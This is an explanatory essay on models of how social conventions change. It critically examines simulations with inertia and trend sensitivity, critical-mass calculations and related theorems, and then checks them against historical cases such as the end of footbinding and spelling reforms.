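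Such a fit would use well over a thousand choices instead of the original's four summary numbers, and it would count an early, lasting switch as a switch. It could also estimate each person's probability of belonging to each class at the same time as the weights, so people would not need to be sorted beforehand. As with the earlier regression, the margins of error should allow for people in the same group influencing each other, and the fit still could not separate the effect of the bonus from that of inertia.

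The analyst could fit the weights to some of the groups and then predict the votes in the others. The first vote after participants see that the bots have switched would be especially informative. In a group with three bots, six explorers and three non-explorers, the published weights predict that about 0.8 people out of nine will move to the alternative in that round, while the straight-line regression predicts about 2.5.

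## Simulated populations compared with pure coordination

Ye and colleagues ran their fitted model on hundreds or thousands of simulated people, far more than the 12 players on a board. When a quarter of the population was committed to the alternative, the alternative took over after a delay. It never took over in a pure coordination model fitted to the same players. This difference depends heavily on the population size and the committed share chosen for the comparison.

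### Take-off time and transition time

Each simulation starts with the committed minority on the alternative and everyone else on the status quo. The take-off time is the last round in which at most 40% of the population uses the alternative before its share reaches 99%. The transition time is the number of rounds from take-off until the share reaches 99%. Both percentages include the committed minority, so if that minority is 25%, the alternative reaches 40% when a fifth of the other people use it.

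Suppose the alternative reaches 42% in round 30, falls to 35%, is at 40% for the last time in round 60 and reaches 99% in round 72. The take-off time is 60 rounds, which includes the false start in round 30, and the transition time is 12 rounds. Because transition times never include false starts, change looks more sudden in any model.

In both models, full adoption is certain if the simulation runs for long enough. The logit rule gives every uncommitted person some chance of choosing the alternative in every round, so eventually they will all choose it at once. That can take longer than any society lasts, so the chance of adoption is informative only within a stated time limit.

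### The comparison at 200 people

For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues simulated 200 people, 50 of them committed, and ran each version 50 times. They fitted the pure coordination model the same way as the full model, but with the weights for inertia and trend sensitivity set to zero. This gave β = 4.8 for explorers and 19.7 for non-explorers.

| Model | Explorers among the uncommitted | Does the alternative spread? | Switching compared with real players |
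|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 50% | Yes, suddenly after a delay | Similar |
| Pure coordination, as fitted | 50% | No | – |
| Pure coordination, more explorers | 70% | Yes, suddenly after a delay | Too frequent and too uniform |
| Pure coordination, non-explorers' β cut to 8.5 | 50% | Yes, suddenly after a delay | Too frequent and too uniform |

The plot of the version that did not spread covers 80,000 rounds, while the other three cover 120 or fewer. In other runs of the full model, simulated people switched on average once every 17 rounds when 20% of the uncommitted were explorers and once every 11 when 60% were. The real players switched about once every 14 rounds.

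So pure coordination can produce both a delay and a sudden change, but in these runs it did so only with unrealistic switching.

### Why the pure coordination model stood still

In a pure coordination model, a person's last choice has no effect on her next one. If she chooses the alternative 20% of the time, she switches in 32% of rounds (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). When most people use the status quo, she can switch rarely only if she almost never tries the alternative, which is why the fitted β for non-explorers is so high. When 25% of the others use the alternative, a non-explorer with β = 19.7 chooses it about once in 19,000 rounds.

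The full model can keep switching low in another way. At the same popularity, a non-explorer has a 0.7% chance of joining the alternative in a given round, but once she has joined, her chance of leaving is only 16% per round. Converts therefore stay for about six rounds on average and accumulate until about 4% of non-explorers are using the alternative at any time.

The pure coordination versions that did spread lack this accumulation. Their formulas imply that, before take-off, the average person changes option once every four or five rounds, about three times as often as the real players did.

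This is the best argument in the comparison for including inertia. Here inertia allows a population of infrequent switchers to build up a minority of converts, although it is usually described as slowing change.

### A difference in critical mass

Calculating the critical mass for each model shows that the two differ only in degree. The difference looks like one of kind at 200 people because the convention spreads in one model and not in the other.

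Let *c* be the committed share, and let *q*(*p*) be the share of other people who would be using the alternative if its popularity stayed at *p*. In a very large population, where luck averages out, popularity can come to rest only where

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*(*p*).

With a small committed minority, this equation has a solution at low popularity, and the alternative gets stuck there. As *c* grows, that solution eventually disappears and the alternative keeps gaining users. Putting the published weights into the equation gives the following critical masses:

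| Model | Explorers among the uncommitted | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100% | 20.7% |
| Full model | 50% | 23.0% |
| Full model | 0% | 25.1% |
| Pure coordination, as fitted | 50% | 29.6% |
| Pure coordination, as fitted | 62% | 27.0% |
| Pure coordination, as fitted | 70% | 25.2% |
| Pure coordination, non-explorers' β cut to 8.5 | 50% | 25.1% |

The simulations used a committed minority of 25%, which is above the critical mass of the full model (23%) but below that of the fitted pure coordination model (almost 30%). With a committed minority of 20%, the old convention would have lasted a very long time in both models. With 33%, which some of the experimental groups had, the convention would have changed in both. The new convention spread in the two altered versions of pure coordination because their critical masses are so close to 25% that ordinary random variation is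 enough to tip the population.

The result also depends on the choice of 50% explorers. In the experiment, 62% of the regular participants were explorers, and at that share the critical mass in the pure coordination model falls to 27%. A population of 200 would then need a smaller random fluctuation to reach critical mass, and the average wait can be roughly estimated at a few thousand rounds. That is still much slower than the full model, but well within the plot's 80,000 rounds.

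### Groups as small as the real ones

Ye and Zino later summarised the comparison by writing that, without the added terms, a model calibrated on individual data fails to capture the experiment's range of group outcomes. The published comparison doesn't quite show this, because the simulated populations had 200 people and the real groups had 12.

Population size matters a great deal when change depends on chance. In the fitted pure coordination model with 200 people, half of them explorers, the alternative settles at about 59 users, including the committed 50. It needs about 91 users before the pull of the majority favours it, so about 30 more people have to happen to choose it at about the same time.

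On a board with three bots, six explorers and three non-explorers, the alternative reaches half the board when three people join the bots. At the start, each explorer has a 10% chance of choosing the alternative in a given round. That chance rises to 21% if one other person joins the bots and to 39% if two do. With these probabilities, the alternative has about a 95% chance of reaching half the board within 20 rounds, though the number of rounds needed would vary a lot between groups.

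That is fairly close to what happened in the experiment, where 16 of 20 groups changed, some quickly and some after a delay. The real boards were more varied, so this calculation does not show that pure coordination fits as well as the full model. The failure to spread at 200 people is an extrapolation, because the experiment included nothing on that scale.

A like-for-like test would simulate both models on copies of the 20 actual boards for 24 rounds and compare how many groups change and when. The code and data in *lzino90/diffusion* should make this fairly easy. If the full model predicted the timing better, that would be stronger evidence than the result at 200 people.

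### Adding only one tendency

Ye and colleagues also tried models with inertia but no trend sensitivity, and vice versa. They report that neither produced the desired patterns, and conclude that both tendencies are necessary.

Trend sensitivity alone probably fails because a person's own last choice still has no effect on her next one. She responds to what others have done, but while popularity is steady she chooses afresh each round, as in pure coordination, so people in the fitted model again either switch too often or never try the alternative.

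It is less clear why inertia alone should fail, since converts accumulate because of inertia. Removing the trend term from the full model while keeping its other weights does not change any of the critical masses above, because there is no trend while popularity is constant. The alternative would still take off in a large population with 25% committed and half explorers.

Ye and colleagues refitted the weights for each variant, instead of removing a term from the full model and keeping the other weights. Refitting is a fair way to compare rival theories, but the result then also depends on the weaknesses of the fitting procedure. An inertia-only model fitted to every individual vote might do better.

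### Population size and the share of explorers

The team simulated larger populations of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 people, varying the share of explorers and keeping 25% of people committed. They averaged 200 runs for each combination of population size and explorer share.

With no explorers, the take-off time grew proportionally faster than the population and reached thousands of rounds. With more than about 5% explorers, the take-off time was moderate and did not depend on population size. When at least half of the uncommitted were explorers, the alternative took off within about 30 rounds. The transition time was never much more than 20 rounds, regardless of population size or take-off time.

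Ye and colleagues suggest that large communities may need explorers in order to change. Explorers mattered so much in these runs because the committed minority was exactly 25% of the population, just short of the 25.1% critical mass without explorers. The alternative could then spread only through chance fluctuations, which are smaller in a large population because individual deviations tend to cancel out. Adding 5% explorers is just enough to bring the critical mass below 25%, so the alternative spreads slowly without relying on chance, and population size hardly matters. With slightly more than 25% committed, the same population would change without explorers.

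A take-off time independent of population size is not unique to the full model either. Ye and colleagues point out that Kreindler and Young reported something similar in 2014 for a different diffusion model, based on coordination alone.

### The map for 1,000 people

The team then fixed the population at 1,000, varied the committed share and the share of explorers, and stopped each run after 50,000 rounds.

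| Committed share | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 19% | No take-off within 50,000 rounds, whatever the share of explorers |
| About 19% to 25% | Depends on the share of explorers |
| Above 25% | Take-off in fewer than 150 rounds, whatever the share of explorers |

In the middle range, the average wait jumps from between 10 and 100 rounds to more than 50,000 when the share of explorers falls below a threshold that depends on the committed share.

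The calculated critical masses run from 20.7% with only explorers to 25.1% with no explorers, so they account for most of this range. The simulations go slightly lower, to 19%, because a population of 1,000 has many opportunities for a lucky run over 50,000 rounds.

Ye and colleagues note that the upper end of the range agrees with the 25% critical mass in the naming game. I would not conclude much from this agreement, because players in that game never saw the whole population, whereas the simulated people do. The weights for non-explorers are also not precise enough to determine a threshold to the nearest percentage point.

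The lower end also depends on the time limit. Ye and colleagues predict that no one will observe change in the real world with less than about 19% committed, because the committed minority would die out or a newer alternative would appear first. Whether they are right depends on how long a round lasts, since 50,000 rounds take about five weeks at a minute each, as in the experiment, but 137 years at a day each. The wait grows so steeply below the threshold that a longer limit would probably not lower the 19% figure by much in a large population, but the figure could be considerably lower in a village of 50 people.

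### What drives the delay, the speed and the chance of adoption

Ye and colleagues attribute the delay to inertia and the sudden spread to trend sensitivity, and Gao and colleagues do the same in their later study of networks. The claim about inertia is better supported than the claim about trend sensitivity.

Inertia delays take-off if everything else stays the same. Without the inertia term, 16% of non-explorers, rather than 4%, would choose the alternative when its popularity was 25%, and the critical mass in a population with no explorers would fall from 25% to about 11%. But those non-explorers would also switch options in more than a quarter of rounds, which is more often than real non-explorers did. If the switching rate is held fixed instead, as Ye and colleagues' fitting procedure tries to do, the model with inertia takes off sooner.

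Trend sensitivity seems to contribute less to the speed of the transition than Ye and colleagues suggest. In a very large population with 25% committed and half explorers, the full model needs about 16 rounds to take the alternative from 45% to 99%. Without the trend term it needs about 18. The pure coordination model with 70% explorers covers the same distance in five:

45% → 48% → 55% → 78% → 97% → 99%.

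The pull of the majority causes the acceleration. Inertia slows the transition because some non-explorers keep the old convention even when nearly everyone else has switched, and trend sensitivity offsets only a little of this. These figures come from the published formula and do not account for chance, so running the public code with the trend weight set to zero would be a useful check.

Trend sensitivity probably matters more before take-off, when the alternative needs a chance fluctuation to spread. If several people happen to choose the alternative in the same round, the rise draws in others who would not have responded to the new level alone. This makes large fluctuations more common, so take-off tends to come sooner. The effect should be strongest in small populations and just below the critical mass.

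The chance of adoption within a realistic time depends mainly on whether the committed minority exceeds the critical mass. Ye and colleagues write that change can happen below 25% if the rest of the population is sensitive enough to trends. But in their simulations, a population with more explorers is both more sensitive to trends and less inert. The critical mass in a large population does not depend on the trend weight, so most of the explorers' advantage must come from their lower inertia and slightly greater responsiveness to popularity. Varying the trend and inertia weights separately would test this directly.

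### Similar curves from other models

A model without a coordination game can also produce a long wait followed by a burst. In *A Minimal Dynamical Model for Incubation-Outbreak Transitions in Social Norm Diffusion*, Wang, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026) divide people into non-supporters, silent supporters and vocal advocates of a new norm. Advocates persuade non-supporters and encourage silent supporters to speak up, but also tire and fall silent themselves.

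Advocacy grows only while the share of silent supporters in the population exceeds the ratio of the rate at which advocates tire to the rate at which they mobilise others. If this ratio is 0.4, more than 40% of the population must be silent supporters. After a small early wave, advocacy can fade almost to nothing while the few remaining advocates keep winning people over. Once the silent group is large enough, advocacy grows rapidly without any outside event.

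The model has no term for trends or for a tendency to repeat one's last choice. It assumes that people who accept the norm never stop supporting it, so converts accumulate as they do with inertia, but in a more extreme way. The model describes beliefs and public support, not a choice between two ways of coordinating, so it is not a direct rival explanation for conventions such as handshakes and spellings. According to *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, researchers also lack a principled method for inferring from data which kind of contagion spread a norm without assuming the answer beforehand.

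Ye and colleagues accept that population models, which describe only the overall number of users, can reproduce both features. Their argument therefore depends on matching individual behaviour as well.

The full model has five free parameters and pure coordination has two, and the procedure fitted both to the same four numbers. The full model should therefore match switching rates better even if its extra terms describe nothing real. The group patterns are fairer evidence because neither model was fitted to them. But after the pure coordination model failed to produce spreading, the team adjusted it by hand in two ways. A search over both of its β values and the share of explorers might have found a better compromise between spreading and realistic switching.

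Such a search could not remove the underlying difficulty, because pure coordination cannot produce both infrequent switching and a growing minority of converts in a large population. A different extension might, such as letting people remember more than one round of others' choices or reconsider only occasionally. Either change would reduce switching and let converts accumulate, without any preference for repeating one's last choice or for joining a rising option. Comparing the full model with these alternatives, each with a similar number of parameters, would be more informative than comparing it with pure coordination alone.

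## What can be proved about trend sensitivity and inertia

In the simulations, explorers were both more sensitive to trends and less inert than non-explorers, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered. With a simple enough model, mathematicians can study one tendency at a time and prove what it does. In *Facilitating innovation diffusion in social networks using dynamic norms*, Zino, Ye and Cao (2022) did this for trend sensitivity, proving that if people are sensitive enough to trends, a new convention will spread no matter how few people start it. The main theorems on inertia come from an older branch of game theory.

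### The trend model

Everyone starts on the status quo. A share ζ of the population then adopts the alternative, all in the same round. From the next round on, everyone chooses again in every round, in one of two ways:

- With probability γ, a person follows the trend. She takes whichever option has just gained users, and repeats her last choice if neither has.
- Otherwise she looks at *k* people picked at random and takes the option that would pay more against them. If the two would pay the same, she takes the status quo.

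The payoffs are those of the coordination game, so the alternative pays more when more than *k*/(2 + α) of the *k* people use it. Write Π(*z*) for the chance of this when the alternative's overall share is *z*. While the alternative is gaining users, its expected change in one round is

*f*(*z*) = (1 − γ)Π(*z*) − *z* + γ.

The final γ stands for the people who follow the trend. Once the alternative starts losing users, the trend followers all choose the status quo and this term disappears.

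For *k* of at least 2, the theorem gives three cases:

| Advantage of the alternative | If γ is above γ* | If γ is below γ* |
|---|---|---|
| α > *k* − 2 | Spreads from any positive share | Spreads from any positive share |
| −1 + 1/(*k* − 1) < α ≤ *k* − 2 | Spreads from any positive share | Spreads only if ζ is above ζ* |
| α ≤ −1 + 1/(*k* − 1) | Spreads from any positive share | Never spreads |

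Here γ* is the level of trend sensitivity above which *f* is positive at every share between 0 and 1, and ζ* is the share above which *f* stays positive. In the first row, the alternative is worth choosing even if only one of the *k* people uses it. In the last row, it is not worth choosing even if *k* − 1 of them do.

"Spreads" means that the alternative comes close to 100% before it comes close to zero, with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent choices is likely to stray from its expected value. So where *f* is positive, the alternative's share of a large population almost certainly rises. The trend therefore stays upward, and the same argument applies to the next round.

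### Three contacts and two equally good options

With *k* = 3 and α = 0, a person who isn't following the trend joins the majority of her three contacts. The chance that at least two of them use the alternative is 3*z*²(1 − *z*) + *z*³, or 3*z*² − 2*z*³. The expected change is therefore

(1 − γ)(3*z*² − 2*z*³) − *z* + γ.

Writing *a* for 1 − γ, this factors into

(1 − *z*)(2*az*² − *az* + 1 − *a*).

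The first factor is positive until everyone has adopted, so the sign depends on the second, which equals zero at

*z* = [1 ± √(1 − 8γ/(1 − γ))]/4.

When γ is greater than 1/9, the number under the root is negative and there is no such *z*. The alternative then gains users at every share, so γ* = 1/9. When γ is below 1/9, there are two solutions. A rising share stalls at the lower one, and the alternative reaches full adoption only if its share starts above the upper one.

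| Trend sensitivity γ | Share at which a small start stalls | Starting share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.11 | 22% | 28% |
| Above 1/9 | Does not stall | Any positive share |

Suppose γ is 0.10 and 5% of people adopt the alternative. Trend-followers raise its share to about 11% and then slowly towards 17%, where chance soon produces a small drop. Everyone who follows the trend now chooses the status quo, and in the next three rounds the alternative's share falls to about 7%, 1% and practically nothing.

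The same thing can happen above 1/9 if the population is too small. With γ at 0.12, the alternative's share rises by only about 0.75 percentage points a round when it is near 25%. Random variation per round is about 0.14 points in a population of 100,000, the size that Zino and colleagues simulated, but about 1.4 points in a population of 1,000. In the smaller population, the share has nearly a 30% chance of falling in each of these slow rounds, so the alternative will probably fail.

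### Worse options, more contacts and ties

The threshold of 1/9 holds for any α above −0.5 and up to 1, so the options need not be equally good. In that range, a person with three contacts finds the alternative worth choosing if two of them use it, but not if only one does. An alternative worth 20% less than the status quo therefore spreads just as easily in this model as one worth twice as much. If the alternative is worth half as much as the status quo or less, it is worth choosing only when all three contacts use it. Π then becomes *z*³, and γ must exceed 2/3 for the alternative to spread.

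Zino and colleagues simulated an alternative worth 20% less that started with 5% of the population, with γ set to 0.12. It took over when people had three contacts but failed when they had five, because the threshold with five contacts is about 0.165.

The threshold keeps rising as people see more of the population. For equally good options, it is about 0.24 when each person has 11 contacts, the number of other players each participant saw in the board game. It approaches 0.5 as the number of contacts grows, because people who go by popularity then join only after about half the population has, and the trend-followers have to make up that half by themselves.

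The rule for ties matters too. Zino and colleagues justify choosing the status quo by citing research on inertia, but a person who has already switched and has inertia would stay with the alternative. Their later tutorial, Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, has people keep their last choice in a tie, although it restates the theorem with the original formula. For four contacts and equally good options, the expected-change formula gives these thresholds:

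| What people do in a tie | Trend sensitivity needed |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.11 |
| Keep their own last choice | 0.165 |
| Choose the status quo | 0.275 |

Keeping one's last choice has the same effect on the expected change as consulting a fifth contact. So even this weak inertia raises the required trend sensitivity by about half, and a preference for the status quo raises it much more.

Zino and colleagues also ran simulations in which a fixed network limited who could meet whom, and people differed in how many contacts they had and how much they gained from the alternative. There was still a threshold, but it depended on the structure of the network and the differences in gains. The theorem does not cover these results.

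### Any rise counts as a trend

The strongest assumption is that people respond to a tiny rise as much as to a large one. If γ is 0.12 and 1% of the population adopts the alternative, about 12% of the population will choose it in the next round just because it has gained users. In the regression on the board game, a rise of one percentage point added only about 0.3 percentage points to a player's chance of choosing the rising option.

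If the response were proportional in this way, then after 1% adopted the alternative, the trend would bring in about 0.3% in the next round and popularity would bring in almost nobody. The alternative would shrink immediately, so the conclusion that any positive share is enough would be false. The fitted model also has a proportional response, which is why its trend weight did not affect the critical mass.

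Zino and colleagues note that their results extend to people who notice a trend only if enough others have switched. If people noticed only rises of at least five percentage points a round, the threshold with three contacts would rise from 0.11 to about 0.17, and at least 5% of the population would have to switch first. Nobody has measured γ, the probability that someone ignores popularity and follows the trend. The experiments on trend messages found small average differences between groups of readers, which don't measure this probability.

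With three contacts and an α in the range above, the model treats the two options identically. Above 1/9, the theorem therefore also implies that a small group returning to the old convention in a single round would start a trend that restored it. A population that switched after every small disturbance would have fads rather than the long-lived conventions that Ye and Zino describe. Where a convention has lasted for decades, people are probably less sensitive to small rises than the theorem requires.

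### Starting users and committed users

The 50% in the first row of the earlier table and the critical mass of about 25% in the naming game measure different things. The first adopters in the trend model create a trend by adopting the alternative, but after that they have no special loyalty to it. If 5% adopt and γ is 0.12, a first adopter has only a 13% chance of choosing the alternative again in the next round. The alternative's share still grows because other people follow the trend.

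A committed minority never leaves. If a share *c* of the population always uses the alternative and nobody follows trends, the expected change in its share *p* is

*c* + (1 − *c*)Π(*p*) − *p*.

This is the formula for *f* with *c* in place of γ. With three contacts and equally good options, the critical mass is therefore also 1/9, or 11%. In the same model without trend sensitivity, a change of convention requires 50% of the population if the first users can leave and 11% if they cannot.

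The match between the formulas also explains how the theorem works. While the alternative is rising, trend-followers act like a committed minority of size γ whose members change every round. *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models* (Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar push from outside, in which an agent tries in every round to make each person adopt one of the options. It also finds that the outcome changes abruptly at a critical probability of success. Unlike a committed minority or a persistent outside agent, however, trend-followers abandon the alternative the first time it falls.

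Zino and colleagues suggest that trend sensitivity could let a smaller committed minority change a convention. Their theorem doesn't cover permanently committed people, but the algebra supports their suggestion. With γ at 0.05, the committed share needed to change the convention in the three-contact model falls from 11% to about 6%, again provided that people respond to any rise, however small.

In *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (2020), some people never change their opinion, so the population cannot reach consensus. The mathematical question becomes where the opinion shares among everyone else settle. These shares can have one resting point or several, depending on how many people are stubborn.

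### Does inertia change which convention prevails?

Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Peyton Young, founded the theory of long-run convention choice in 1993. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, a convention changes when enough people happen to make the same mistake at once. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the convention that takes more mistakes to leave, which is the better option in the coordination game used here.

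Norman (2003), in *The Evolution of Coordination under Inertia*, added a penalty for switching, equivalent to a bonus for staying put. Suppose that, in a population of 100 people, the alternative is worth 50% more than the status quo (α = 0.5) and nobody switches unless it would raise their payoff by more than 0.2.

| | No inertia | Staying worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Status-quo users switch when the alternative has | Over 40% | Over 48% |
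| Alternative users switch back when it has | Under 40% | Under 32% |
| Simultaneous mistakes needed to leave the status quo | 41 | 32 |
| Simultaneous mistakes needed to leave the alternative | 61 | 52 |

Inertia reduces the number of mistakes needed to leave each convention by the same amount, so the alternative still prevails in the long run. Norman proved that this holds in general for two options, as long as the cost of switching doesn't exceed the most a person could gain by it.

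More surprisingly, inertia shortens the wait. Without inertia, 35 people who stray to the alternative all go back in the next round, barring further mistakes. With inertia, nobody wants to switch in either direction while the alternative's share is between 32% and 48%, so the 35 stay and later mistakes can add to them one by one. Converts accumulated for the same reason in the simulations with inertia. *Rapid Evolution under Inertia* (Norman, 2006) extended the result to pure coordination games with more than two options, provided that the same convention prevails in the long run with and without inertia.

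These results are about how fast the expected wait grows as mistakes become rare. The wait itself can be far longer than any society would last, with or without inertia. If each of the 100 people makes a mistake once in 100 rounds, inertia cuts the expected wait from roughly 10⁵⁴ rounds to roughly 10³⁸.

The cost of switching also has to be the same in both directions. Norman notes that the worse convention can prevail if the cost is sufficiently one-sided, as when adopting a new technical standard is expensive and going back is free. In the two-option game with rare mistakes, the same method of counting mistakes shows that this happens once the cost of leaving the status quo exceeds α. Inertia therefore doesn't change the long-run winner when it applies equally to whichever option a person currently uses, but a bias towards the established option can.

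### When costly mistakes are rarer

The result about waiting assumes a fixed rate of mistakes. Under the logit rule, a bonus for staying makes mistakes rarer, because a status-quo user has more to lose by trying the alternative. With β = 5 and equally good options, someone who sees nobody using the alternative tries it 0.7% of the time without the bonus and 0.25% of the time with a bonus of 0.2.

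The long-run winner is still the same. Suppose one randomly chosen person revises her choice at a time, staying is worth δ, and the alternative's payoff is ahead by *D* before that bonus. Going up by one user is then more likely than coming back down by a factor of

[1 + exp(β(δ + *D*))] / [1 + exp(β(δ − *D*))],

apart from a factor for the number of people on each side, which cancels over the whole range. This ratio is above 1 when *D* is positive and below 1 when it is negative, whatever δ is. Between no users and full adoption, *D* climbs in equal steps from −1 to 1 + α. If α is positive, the upward pulls outweigh the downward ones, so the population is more often entirely on the alternative than entirely on the status quo. If α is zero, as for handshakes and bows, the two are equally common in the long run with or without inertia.

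However, the bonus lengthens the wait, because at a given β it makes every upward step below the threshold less likely, both in itself and compared with the step back down. In Norman's 2003 paper, where the cost of switching varies at random between people and over time, inertia also makes the extremes harder to leave. It still speeds up change on balance, but only if the average cost is not too high. So there is no general theorem that inertia speeds up or slows down a change of convention. Its effect depends on what causes people's mistakes and on whether they all revise at once.

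### Change that does not slow down in large populations

A model in which the expected wait for change grows extremely fast with population size does little to explain how a country changes its spelling. Kreindler and Young (2014) looked for conditions under which the logit rule gives fast change in a population of any size. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, later proved an upper limit on the expected wait that does not depend on the network's structure.

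The alternative has to be good enough, or people error-prone enough, that it never gets stuck at a low share. If everyone sees the whole population and β is 3, the alternative must be worth about 82% more than the status quo. At β = 5, it must be worth about ten times as much. Tight local groups help a great deal, according to *The dynamics of social innovation* (2011), because people can coordinate with a few neighbours first.

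Inertia makes this condition much harder to meet. If staying is worth 0.2 and β is 3, the advantage needed rises from 82% to about 220% by the same calculation. In a large population, an alternative worth twice as much as the status quo would spread quickly without inertia but get stuck with it. Inertia can therefore affect which convention people use for centuries, even though it doesn't change which one eventually wins.

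Some of this literature uses "inertia" in a different sense. *Understanding Norm Change* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2017) uses "cultural inertia" to mean a population's slowness to adopt a better norm. It shows that a strong need to coordinate produces this slowness, even if nobody is attached to their own last choice. Payoffs in the model combine a coordination game, with weight *c*, and a game in which other people's choices don't matter. If the new norm is worth twice as much as the old one, the old norm can survive only when *c* is at least one half.

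None of these theorems covers the fitted model, which combines inertia and trend sensitivity with logit errors and a committed minority. So only simulations show how long a population of 200 or 1,000 takes to change in that model.

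## Records of real conventions and popular choices

Historical records cover changes that took decades, so they can show whether real conventions persist for a long time and then change quickly. They are less useful for explaining why, because most give only the number of people who used an option, not the sequence of choices each person made.

### The end of footbinding in China

For centuries, families in rural China wrapped their daughters' feet tightly to keep them small. The Manchu government began trying to abolish the practice in 1665, according to Ye and Zino, but at the start of the 20th century the vast majority of women in northern rural counties still had bound feet. Families there began to abandon foot binding in the 1910s, and the change took about 30 years. In a group of families south of Beijing, 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet and no woman born after 1919 did,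 according to figures from the political scientist Gerry Mackie cited in Big Think's *How to Change Society*.

*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains footbinding as a convention. Bound feet improved a girl's marriage prospects, so no family could safely stop alone. Many parents then publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet, and as support grew, other parents stopped fearing for their own daughters' prospects. In this account, families had been waiting for each other, much like the laboratory societies that changed colour after a poll. The explanation does not require inertia or trend sensitivity.

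Other researchers think that work mattered more than marriage. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed surveys of elderly women from 12 inland provinces. Girls who did handicraft work, especially for sale, were more likely to have had bound feet, while knowing about government bans as a girl made no detectable difference. The book *Bound Feet, Young Hands* also seeks to explain the decline through changes in the work of women and girls. If girls' handwork lost its value, each family had a reason to stop binding regardless of what its neighbours did, and the rapid decline would not have required coordination.

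*Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) challenges the marriage explanation with data on 7,314 rural women, two-thirds of whom did not marry into a higher social position and 22% of whom married into a lower one. This is good evidence against the idea that bound feet usually let women marry up, but weaker evidence against Mackie's account, because a convention could persist if an unbound daughter would merely have married worse than her neighbours.

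The surveys contain data on individuals, but parents normally decided only once for each daughter, so there are no repeated choices for the same girl to check for inertia. Comparing sisters might help. It would suggest inertia if parents who had bound an older daughter's feet were more likely to bind a younger one's than neighbours deciding for a first daughter in the same year. However, lasting differences in wealth or work between families could produce the same pattern.

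In Taiwan, the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920, according to the blog post *what led to the demise of foot binding*. Binding usually began in early childhood, and most adults of 1920 were already past that age in 1905. Many women must therefore have unbound their own feet as adults, which is a different decision from whether to bind a daughter's. Japan ruled Taiwan throughout those years, however, so government pressure may explain much of the speed of the decline.

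### Spelling changes with and without an authority

Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, studied 2,541 changes in Spanish and English, using Google's counts of words in books published between 1800 and 2008. They divided the changes into three groups:

- 23 Spanish spellings that the Royal Spanish Academy changed in 1815, 1884, 1911 or 1954, such as "quando" to "cuando".
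- 900 American spellings, such as "center", that dictionaries and reformers promoted but nobody could impose.
- 1,618 changes that they classed as unregulated. Nearly all concern two equivalent endings of the Spanish past subjunctive, *-ra* and *-se*. The rest are the accent in "sólo" (only) and 46 cases of American expressions replacing British ones, such as "garbage" for "rubbish".

Their model has three kinds of writer. A share *c* always uses one form. Of the others, a share *g* follows the authority, and the rest copy existing usage in proportion, so that if 30% of current usage is the new form, they use it 30% of the time. For a change that an authority promotes, the committed writers keep the old form and

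next year's share = (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*) × this year's share + (1 − *c*)*g*.

For unregulated changes, the authority is neutral and the committed writers use the new form. The fitted values imply very different speeds once the new form accounts for half of all usage:

| Change | *g* | *c* | Share 10 years later | Share 50 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy's reforms | 20% | 0.6% | 92% | 97% |
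| American spellings | 2% | 0.3% | 58% | 75% |
| "sólo" | 0.3% | 2% | 59% | 80% |
| *-ra* endings | about 0 | 0.5% | 52% | 61% |
| American expressions | about 0 | 0.2% | 51% | 55% |

Amato and colleagues conclude that change is sharp under a formal authority, smoother under an informal one, and slow when committed users drive it without any authority. The evidence for the Academy's influence is fairly strong because the spellings changed around the time of the reforms, which came in four different years. But the new spellings already averaged 42% of usage in the year of the reform, so the Academy may have partly endorsed changes that were under way.

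The difference between the other two groups is less clear. "Sólo" spread slightly faster than the American spellings, but the curve alone doesn't show whether an authority or a committed minority drove the change. An authority with no committed minority closes a fraction *g* of the remaining gap each year, and a committed minority with no authority closes a fraction *c* in the same way. Because the two formulas have the same form, the choice between them had to rest on the historical background.

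"Sólo" is also a doubtful example of unregulated change. The Academy added the accented form to its dictionary in 1956 and withdrew it in 2010. Ye and Zino describe a rapid return to "solo" in the 2010s and suggest ease of typing on American keyboards as a possible reason, but the Academy's decision is at least as plausible.

The data don't track individual writers, and some apparent inertia comes from the books themselves. "Quando" never quite disappeared after 1815, mainly because publishers reissued old works and printed historical documents. The model treats these texts as the work of committed writers, although nobody was choosing how to spell the word. "Behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours". Few writers would spell the singular one way and the plural the other, so the gap may exist because the singular and plural appear in different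 kinds of books.

Earlier research on individuals' use of the Spanish subjunctive endings *-ra* and *-se* found that most people use only one of them, and that those who alternate tend to prefer *-se*. This pattern favours *-ra*, whereas inertia would keep people using whichever ending they already used. Over two centuries, *-ra* rose from about 20% to about 80% of uses.

The model includes no inertia or trend sensitivity. It also includes no real coordination, because a writer who wanted to match the majority would not use a form 30% of the time when it made up only 30% of usage. The model's good fit doesn't rule out any of these influences, since Amato and colleagues did not test a version that included them.

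### What a curve cannot identify

Footbinding persisted for centuries and then disappeared in a generation. This resembles the delay and rapid spread in Ye and colleagues' simulations, but many other processes produce the same pattern.

The marketing researcher Frank Bass proposed one of the simplest in 1969. If *F* is the share of people who have adopted a product, then

new adopters per year, as a share of the population = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*).

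Here *p* is the rate at which people adopt on their own, and *q* measures how strongly existing adopters influence the rest. With *q* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.0001, adoption takes about 13 years to reach 10% and another nine to reach 90%. Cutting *p* to one in a million raises the time to 10% to 22 years, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes nine. People in this model do not need to match anyone, and they never abandon what they adopted, so they make no repeated choices that inertia could affect.

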